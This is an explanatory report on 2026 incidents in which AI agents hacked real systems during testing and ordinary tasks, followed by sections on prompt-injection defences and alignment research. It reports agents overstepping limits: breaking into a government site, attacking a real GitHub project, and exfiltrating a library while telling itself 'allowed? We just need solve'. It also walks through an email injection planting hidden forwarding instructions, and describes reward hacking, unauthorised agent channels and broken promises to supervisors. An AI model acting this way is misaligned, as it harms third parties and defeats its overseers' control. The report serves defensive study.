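Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 launched the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". Momentum would also explain AISI's result, because the agent had already chosen its victim and prepared the code by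 the time AISI's edits took effect. The PyPI case shows the same pattern. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since.

AISI's investigation is independent of the company that trained the model, but not of the organisation that designed the test. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is giving METR the British transcripts for a separate review. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic covers a different subject, how the company uses AI in its own research, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

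### One contractor and three developers

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. According to The Indian Express, Meta told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, identifies the model as Muse Spark. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a mistake also gave OpenAI's models internet access during an exercise involving Irregular, and the models hacked a real website with the same name as their fictional target.

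These incidents involved the same network failure as Anthropic's. The companies differ mainly in how they describe it. Meta pointed to its contractor's error, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and committed to fixing the problem as if it were responsible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that this is a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than a set of independent model failures. The article is right about the open connections, since three developers relied on one contractor, but it is less convincing about the models, because all three developers' models attacked a real company once they could reach one.

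Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sees this recurrence across developers as a sign that the tendency is stubborn and not specific to one company's training. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical. She told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and she worries that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Her objection applies to every case so far, because each of these agents had instructions to break into something.

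### The Medicare website

The agent that entered an Australian government system on June 18 had no such instructions. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* reports that the OpenAI agent was researching public spending on healthcare when it was blocked from some information. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and accessed three other government systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on September 24 that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The reporting service holds aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims and payments.

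The Medicare case probably did less harm than the PyPI package, but it matters more for judging the risk to the public. AISI had written in August that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. In September, Anthropic called such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The Medicare case involved an OpenAI agent, so it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong about its own models, but it does show that an agent can break into a system while pursuing a harmless goal.

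OpenAI has since said that its agents affected dozens of third parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems, with Hugging Face the most serious case. It also cancelled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its scope reliably enough. Before these disclosures, in May 2026, METR published a study of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to The Decoder, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

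### Why the rates can't be compared

The rate in Anthropic's July report is 6 out of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate in AISI's report is 10 out of 122, or 8.2%, about 1,900 times as high. The table adds the figures from Anthropic's later search and splits AISI's runs by model, using the count of nine Mythos 5 runs in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

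| Records searched | Total | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The AISI and Anthropic runs differed in both internet access and tasks. Every AISI agent had access to the open internet, whereas Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, whether or not Claude did. AISI set one challenge repeatedly, sometimes with a prompt that made it look unsolvable, while Anthropic's total covers a range of exercises, including many that a model could presumably finish without looking elsewhere.

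The two organisations also searched differently and counted different things. AISI's staff checked all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. Anthropic's first search, done by an AI agent, missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further case of similar severity. The apparent rate fell about 3,000-fold because Anthropic had added transcripts in which an incident was very unlikely, and the agents were no safer than before. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude got into someone else's system, while AISI counted attempts. The attack on the GitHub maintainer failed, so Anthropic would have left it out of its July count.

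Comparing models within AISI's test is more reasonable, but The Hacker News warns that AISI did not establish that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its GitHub credentials and some instructions for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents used them. Four of Anthropic's six runs were also attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company.

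Simulated tests can give every model the same task and access. Anthropic built one in which the only solution lies outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is better evidence of a difference between models than any of the incident counts, but the test was designed to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary work. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

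## How can an agent be limited so that a bad instruction does little damage?

In most of the 2026 incidents, the agents took harmful actions without any outsider deceiving them. In prompt injection, an outsider tries to deceive the agent by planting instructions. Nobody has found a way to make a model ignore every planted instruction, so much of the security work aims to limit what an agent can do after it obeys one. These limits can also contain the damage from a model's own shortcuts or a manager's careless order, though some do this better than others.

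### From a stranger's email to a tool call

Suppose that Dana asks her agent to summarise the day's email. The agent can read her inbox and send messages from her account.

1. The harness sends the model Dana's request and a list of tools, including one that reads the inbox and one that sends email.
2. The model returns a call to the inbox tool, and the harness fetches 20 new messages. One comes from a stranger. Below an ordinary sales pitch, in white letters on a white background, it tells any AI assistant to find messages about bank accounts, forward them to a certain address and leave this out of the summary.
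3. The harness adds all 20 messages to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The stranger's paragraph and Dana's request are now parts of one long text.
4. The model returns a call that searches for messages about bank accounts, then a call that forwards them. Dana has allowed the agent to search and send, so the harness runs both.
5. The model returns a tidy summary of the other 19 messages.

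The stranger didn't need Dana's password, and every call passed the permission check. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, uses much the same attack as its example.

Dana may not find out, because she sees only the summary. In most of the test scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an injection counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The record of tool calls would reveal the theft, but few users read them.

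### A deputy with two masters

Security engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so it let the compiler overwrite the records.

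The customer had no right to touch the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to keep their authority apart. Dana's agent is in the same position. The stranger can't send mail from Dana's account, but the agent can, and it used Dana's authority on the stranger's behalf.

Tymshare's engineers could have made the compiler refuse a list of file names, but they would have had to update the list whenever anyone added a sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

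This remedy relies on the compiler handling the two files in separate lines of code. A model has no such separation, as David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He wrote the article in December 2025 because he often heard colleagues compare the two attacks and wanted to correct them. In SQL injection, a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of database code can make the database reveal or change its contents. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the command with a gap in it and supply the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets that text as a command.

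The cure works because a database treats commands and values differently. A model instead receives one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Training it to give some text priority and marking outside text, as harnesses already do, only make confusion less likely. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording them. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises operators to reduce its likelihood and impact, and to consider doing without a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

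### Limits that don't depend on the model

David C reports a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's email, Dana's agent could do only what the stranger could do, which is very little. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent from filing the message or adding a meeting to Dana's calendar, so operators usually choose a milder restriction.

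A natural first step is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Writing a summary requires reading but not sending, so the harness can leave out the sending tool for this task. The model might still obey the stranger, but it would have no tool for sending anything. The shared package service at OpenAI broke this rule by letting agents write where they only needed to read.

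Access can also expire. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards. An agent hijacked on Tuesday then can't use the access it had for Monday's job, and a stolen credential soon stops working. But short-lived credentials don't protect against an injection that arrives during the task. They also work poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every morning, because the agent needs the same access each time.

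The harness can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and most emails. Dana would probably refuse if the harness showed her the unfamiliar address and the attached bank messages. She might approve if she saw only "Allow the assistant to send email?" for the fifteenth time that day. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users who click through such requests may create only an illusion of oversight. The harness can use either an AI agent or a fixed rule to determine when to request approval. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an AI agent that evaluates proposed actions and asks for confirmation of the high-impact ones. A fixed rule, such as "ask before every message to a new recipient", will interrupt Dana more often, but the wording of an email can't prevent the request.

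An agent without an email tool can still leak data. If it can open web pages, an attacker can tell it to open an address on the attacker's server with Dana's bank details written into the address. The server records every address requested, so the details leak before any page appears. Restricting outbound traffic means limiting which machines and addresses the agent can contact. Google applies fixed rules outside the model to the links that Gemini may open, because no detector catches every injection. The Frontier Model Forum describes another defence, which blocks automatic visits to addresses that are not already in a public index. An address containing Dana's bank details is very unlikely to be in one.

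An agent is especially dangerous if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison named the lethal trifecta in 2025. The retailer's customer-service agent had all three. The Frontier Model Forum relays a proposal to forbid the combination until models resist injection better. Under that rule, an operator chooses which property to give up. Dana's agent could read only messages from senders she trusts, see only part of the inbox, or send only to recipients she has approved.

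The trifecta describes only data theft, though, so an operator who relies on it alone can miss other harm. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete files or change the bank account number on an invoice if it follows a planted instruction. The operator therefore needs to limit what the agent can write as well as what it can send.

Having the agent's own model write the limits for each task saves people tedious work, but those limits may permit attacks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this approach on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. In Progent, one of the defences tested, the model writes a list of permitted actions, which ordinary software then enforces. The software enforced the lists correctly, but the lists permitted attacks that succeeded 676 times in total, on 14 of the 15 models. Within one family of models, the attack success rate rose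 from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and did not write lists good enough to compensate.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds something like Hardy's remedy around the model instead of inside it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the text the tools return. A quarantined model reads that text but can't call any tools.

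Suppose Dana asks the agent to find the electrician's latest invoice and email the amount to her accountant, Priya. The planner writes a short program before anything opens the invoice:

```
invoice = find_email("latest invoice from the electrician")
amount = quarantined_model("What is the amount due?", invoice)
send_email(to="Priya", body=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can at most return a misleading answer. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injection can change the value stored under a name such as "amount" but can't send instructions back to the planner.

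The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. If the quarantined model returned Dana's bank details instead of the amount, and Priya wasn't allowed to see them, the interpreter would block the message.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The planner produces a program *P*(*u*, *d*) from the user's request *u* and the tool descriptions *d*. Everything that the tools return, *x*, enters only as data while the program runs. An attacker who controls part of *x* can therefore influence values and which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. Influencing the branch can still do harm. For example, if Dana's program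 pays overdue invoices and files the rest, a forged due date will trigger a payment.

CaMeL's guarantee therefore also depends on its policies. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Policies also protect against causes that the separation does not address. In the retailer's case, CaMeL would keep a planted instruction away from the planner. But a planner prone to taking forbidden shortcuts could write one into the program, and a planner given a careless order would write a careless program. A policy that customer records may not go to outside addresses would stop the email in all three cases, but someone has to foresee the leak and write the policy beforehand.

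#### What it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, which a coordinating agent divides among four specialised agents. Putting CaMeL around each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop is much larger for smaller models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, while the amount of text the models processed per task more than tripled.

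Some of this loss comes from poor programming. The planner writes code for data it has never seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns and must use that description correctly. In 68% of cases, one small model failed to produce a program that would run. This part of the loss should shrink as models improve, a trend that Peters-Gill and colleagues observe.

Other tasks don't fit the design at all. If Dana says "do whatever the plumber's email asks", the planner can't choose the steps without reading the email. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey covering 41 works on defences, isolating the planner undermines any task whose next step depends on what the agent reads. Better models won't remove this limitation, because the design prevents the planner from using the information these tasks require.

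Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, which derives its rules from the tools' technical descriptions instead of having a model write them. It permits an action only if the user's request itself states the recipient, the amount or any other detail that determines whom the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, compared with 20 against CaMeL, and CapLite used less than a fifth as much text. However, models using CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. If Dana wrote "my accountant" instead of giving Priya's address, CapLite would have to ask Dana to confirm the address.

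#### Where the guarantee ends

Telling an agent to follow the instructions in a document, such as the plumber's email, also creates a security gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a benchmark task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planner wrote a program that went through the file and called whichever tool each instruction required, so an attacker who could edit the file could control the agent. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks it aims to prevent. That is fair, since the user hands authority to whoever wrote the file, but people do give such orders.

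CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't extend from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. A coordinating agent obtained the records from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents' plans didn't change, but the coordinator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats such requests as coming from its user. That planner read the planted text and added a step to its program to send the outside email.

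Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent, some tool returns untrusted text, and the agents can include tool results in their requests to each other, then some user instruction will let the untrusted text alter a plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. The instruction channel may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the receiving planner can't see what is in the data channel. On their injection benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points. The attacks came from an existing benchmark and were fairly easy to resist, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence.

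No version of CaMeL guarantees that a value is true. An injected invoice can still make the agent tell Priya the wrong amount.

### How often injections succeed in 2026

An operator who can't accept CaMeL's drawbacks depends more on the model's own resistance to attack. The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that pays members of the public to attack AI models. In a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers could adapt as they went, but Gray Swan's contests include jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules, as well as injections, so the rates don't measure injection alone.

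Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that tests only prompt injections hidden in what an agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that at least one of up to 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The attacks come from Gray Swan's contests, where people developed them with live feedback, though probably against other models. With differences this large, an operator's choice of model may matter more than most other precautions.

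The public contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 has the best-documented design, though newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause, and could watch the agent's response and revise their text before submitting it. A real attacker would usually have to guess most of this. But each attempt allowed only one piece of planted text and one turn by the agent, so the contest left out attacks that build up over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and they don't estimate how often attacks happen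 in practice.

Such scores can change a lot when attackers adapt. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on PIPETTE, a training method intended to make small models more resistant. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them, so part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks.

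The same researchers found that a large number of test attacks can be misleading. They trained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. The copy trained on more attacks did worse against attacks it had never seen. At its weakest, it fell for attacks on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. A vendor's claim that its agent withstood thousands of attacks may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

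How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without additional safeguards. For the newer Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency summarising Anthropic's own test report, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents.

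| Test | Could attackers adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan contest, November 2026 | Yes, live | 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt |
| Injection benchmark, as reported by iAfrica | Attacks came from contests | 2.3% to 94.3% within 15 attacks |
| PIPETTE, as reported by Help Net Security | Yes, about 250 rewrites | Up to 10% of 40 selected tasks |
| Fable 5 coding test, as reported by Digital Applied | Yes, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
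| Dziemian and colleagues, older models | Yes, live | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt |

The rates count different things, so a lower rate in one row than in another doesn't mean the agent is safer. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, in a contest in spring 2025. The difference between that rate and the 2.8% of November 2026 isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the tasks had changed and the attackers had gained another year and a half of practice.

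### Why a low rate may not be low enough

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring until the attacker tries repeatedly. Suppose somebody makes 500 independent attempts:

- chance that one attempt fails: 0.99
- chance that all 500 fail: 0.99^500 = 0.0066, or about 0.7%
- chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.0066 = 99.3%

To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 500 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. Every rate recorded in the contests was much higher.

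Real attempts are not fully independent, because on some tasks every variation of an attack fails, and on others the first one works. If attempts on Opus 4.6 had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would have made success practically certain well before the 200th. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.5, with 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 99%. The 99.3% figure is therefore too pessimistic for repeated attacks on one agent doing one task, but it may be closer for an attacker who emails 500 people whose agents are doing different things.

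Detection can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their text and the failures can reveal them early. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, blocking the sender after 50 attempts instead of 500 cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 99.3% to 39.5%.

Operators usually combine several defences, and here too the combined protection depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an attack has to pass a filter on incoming text, the model's own training and a check on outgoing actions, and each misses 5% of attacks. If they miss independently, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of attacks get through, or 1 in 8,000.

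Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three layers together, for a reason that the layers share:

- attacks that exploit the shared weakness: 0.02
- other attacks that pass all three layers: 0.98 × 0.000125 = 0.00012
- total: 0.0201, or about 2%

With the shared weakness, the system fails about 160 times as often as the first calculation implied. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the total failure rate would stay at 2%.

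Such weaknesses are easy to build in. If the filter, the agent and the final check all run on similar models, wording that confuses one may confuse the others. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* surveys 41 works on defences and counts 18 that rely heavily on an additional language model. The 2% in the calculation is only an illustration, but an operator has little reason to assume that the true figure is close to zero. Adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding another similar one. For example, persuasive wording can't get an email past a fixed list of approved recipients, although a software bug or a careless entry on the list still could.

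### Should sensitive work use agents at all?

AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, concludes that organisations should not use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack on agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. The user asks the agent to check untrusted software for security problems, a task that vendors advertise. Instructions planted in the software then make the agent run the attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite the agent's built-in protections.

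The Frontier Model Forum accepts the risk and tries to manage it. Its guidance places defences in the model, the surrounding system, the harness and the tools, and divides responsibility among developers, operators, toolmakers and users. It combines fixed limits with AI-based detection because fixed limits alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful.

Neither AI Now nor the Frontier Model Forum trusts a model to separate instructions from data, and both doubt that tired people will catch every bad action. They disagree about whether the remaining protections are good enough. AI Now thinks operators will struggle to fix a problem in the model's design with protections outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum expects well-chosen limits to keep the damage tolerable for many uses, a view that also suits the companies that sell the agents.

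AI Now's demonstration shows that an attack is possible despite the protections it tested, but not how often such attacks succeed or whether stricter isolation would stop them. An operator could run the software check on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection, then delete the machine. The attacker's commands would still run, but they couldn't steal credentials or reach other systems over the network.

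David C's test seems the most useful way to choose between the two positions. An operator should assume that an attacker controls every tool the agent can call, and ask whether the worst result is bearable. It probably is for Dana's summary, with the sending tool removed and outside links blocked. AI Now's advice is right for an agent that can open valves at a chemical plant and also reads email from suppliers, because the worst result there is not bearable.

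Security reviews are harder to make safe, even on the disposable machine. AI Now also warns against using an agent's output to inform security-critical decisions if the agent has read untrusted data. Text planted in that data could make the agent report that a malicious program is safe, and a person with full access might then install it. Limits on the agent's tools don't prevent that, so the operator needs other evidence about the program before trusting the report.

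## What does alignment research add that security controls cannot?

Security controls limit what an agent can do, but they don't determine what it will try to do with the access it has, or why. An agent that answers customers needs access to their records and a way to send them messages. If its reporting tool fails, it might email those records to an outside service. Whether it does depends on the model's tendencies, which come largely from training. Alignment researchers study how training produces these tendencies, measure how strong they are and look for ways to change them.

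### How training can reward leaving scope

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did on the way to a reward. For coding and other technical work, developers often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on the model's code. Such a program usually doesn't check how the model got the result. In a comment on August 8, Willison (2026) suspected that this kind of training was the key to understanding the Hugging Face incident.

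Broken tasks make this much worse. Suppose that no legitimate method can finish a certain training task, and the model attempts it 100 times. In 98 attempts it stays within scope and fails. In the other 2 it leaves scope, gets the right result and earns a reward of 1. A common form of training compares each attempt's reward with the average, here 0.02, and makes the steps in that attempt more or less likely in proportion to the difference:

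- attempts that left scope: 1 − 0.02 = +0.98
- attempts that stayed within scope: 0 − 0.02 = −0.02

Training reinforces only leaving scope. If the task had worked and 60 of the 98 legitimate attempts had succeeded, the average reward would have been 0.62, and every success would have received +0.38, legitimate or not. Training still would not have discouraged leaving scope, but the model would mostly have learned the intended method.

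OpenAI found real cases of this when it reviewed the training behind the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a test copy of a social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had administrator privileges. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and it received the reward.

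Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, and it used the resulting access to copy the original into its submission, which earned a high reward. Its written reasoning, which OpenAI published, includes the line "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The training process rewarded both the copying and the habit of settling doubts about what is allowed in favour of completing the task.

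A security team should fix the flaw in the test interface, but the fix wouldn't remove what the model had already learned. OpenAI had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed, yet its review found that probing of infrastructure outside the task's bounds rose during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. The probing included searching for hidden files and evaluation code, inspecting network settings, and testing the limits of the supplied tools. It was especially common when the expected tools or internet access did not work.

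This evidence suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. The published rates cover part of one training run, and they come from automated monitors that OpenAI had tuned with hindsight to find this behaviour. A model also becomes more capable as it trains, so it might probe more because it has learned how. Separating these explanations would require training two copies of a model, one with the broken tasks and one without, and comparing them. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

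Training on a legitimate skill can also have side effects. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own channel, usually after one left itself a note in shared storage and another found it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training with the official tool, where cooperation is rewarded.

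OpenAI is adding graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Penalising every shortcut would be a poor alternative, because people often want an agent to find a quicker way. The graders reward an agent that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops. In the example above, an honest report of failure would then earn more than the 2 successful attempts that went out of scope, provided the grader noticed the violations. If it missed them, training would reward going out of scope undetected.

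### Measuring a tendency

Ability tests measure whether a model can break into a system when testers tell it to try, switch off its filters and give it plenty of time. Propensity tests measure how often a model leaves its authorised scope when it has the chance but hasn't been told to. Ability and propensity can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Yet it stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

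An operator can't tell from a list of permissions how often a model will misuse its tools and credentials, because two models with the same ones may differ widely. But this tendency, unlike an ability, also depends heavily on circumstances, including the instructions the model has received.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that counts how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic instructions it uses in research with the fuller instructions and the version of the harness that its customers' agents receive. With the customer setup, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level in preliminary experiments. OpenAI's technical report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness and instructions in one passage and to those of Codex in another.

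If the result holds up, this safeguard is one of the easiest in the field to adopt, since it requires no retraining. The July agents ran without it. OpenAI gives only the relative change, but the absolute rate matters more. Suppose half of 20,000 agents would try to compromise outside infrastructure under research instructions. After a hundredfold drop, 100 would still try, and in July a single agent that found a way out could tell the others.

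The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness, or show that the underlying tendency has gone. A model that behaves well because of its instructions may behave badly when a researcher, a customer or an outside testing body replaces them. Some models respond to instructions much better than others, as the replays of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 showed. OpenAI designed its test around behaviour it had already seen, so a good score is weaker evidence about forms of misconduct that nobody has thought to test.

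Codex can also use a second model to review any tool call that needs elevated permissions. The reviewer either blocks a risky call or prompts the user to confirm it. When OpenAI ran this reviewer over records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The reviewer checks whether an action suits the task, which a fixed list of permissions cannot do, but it can be wrong, like any other model.

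### Models that work for the grader

A model may behave well in a test because it wants what its developer wants, or because it has learned what graders reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, the two produce exactly the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure it by changing those beliefs:

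1. The researchers write two sets of artificial documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other swaps the two preferences.
2. They train one copy of a model on each set, so that each copy absorbs a different belief.
3. Both copies then face the same choice. In one test, the model has made an explicit promise to a supervisor and can finish its task only by breaking it.
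4. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows how much the belief about the grader matters.

Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would be easier, but a capable model might disbelieve the statement, or recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty:

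- early version: 40% − 24% = 16 percentage points
- late version: 87% − 9% = 78 percentage points

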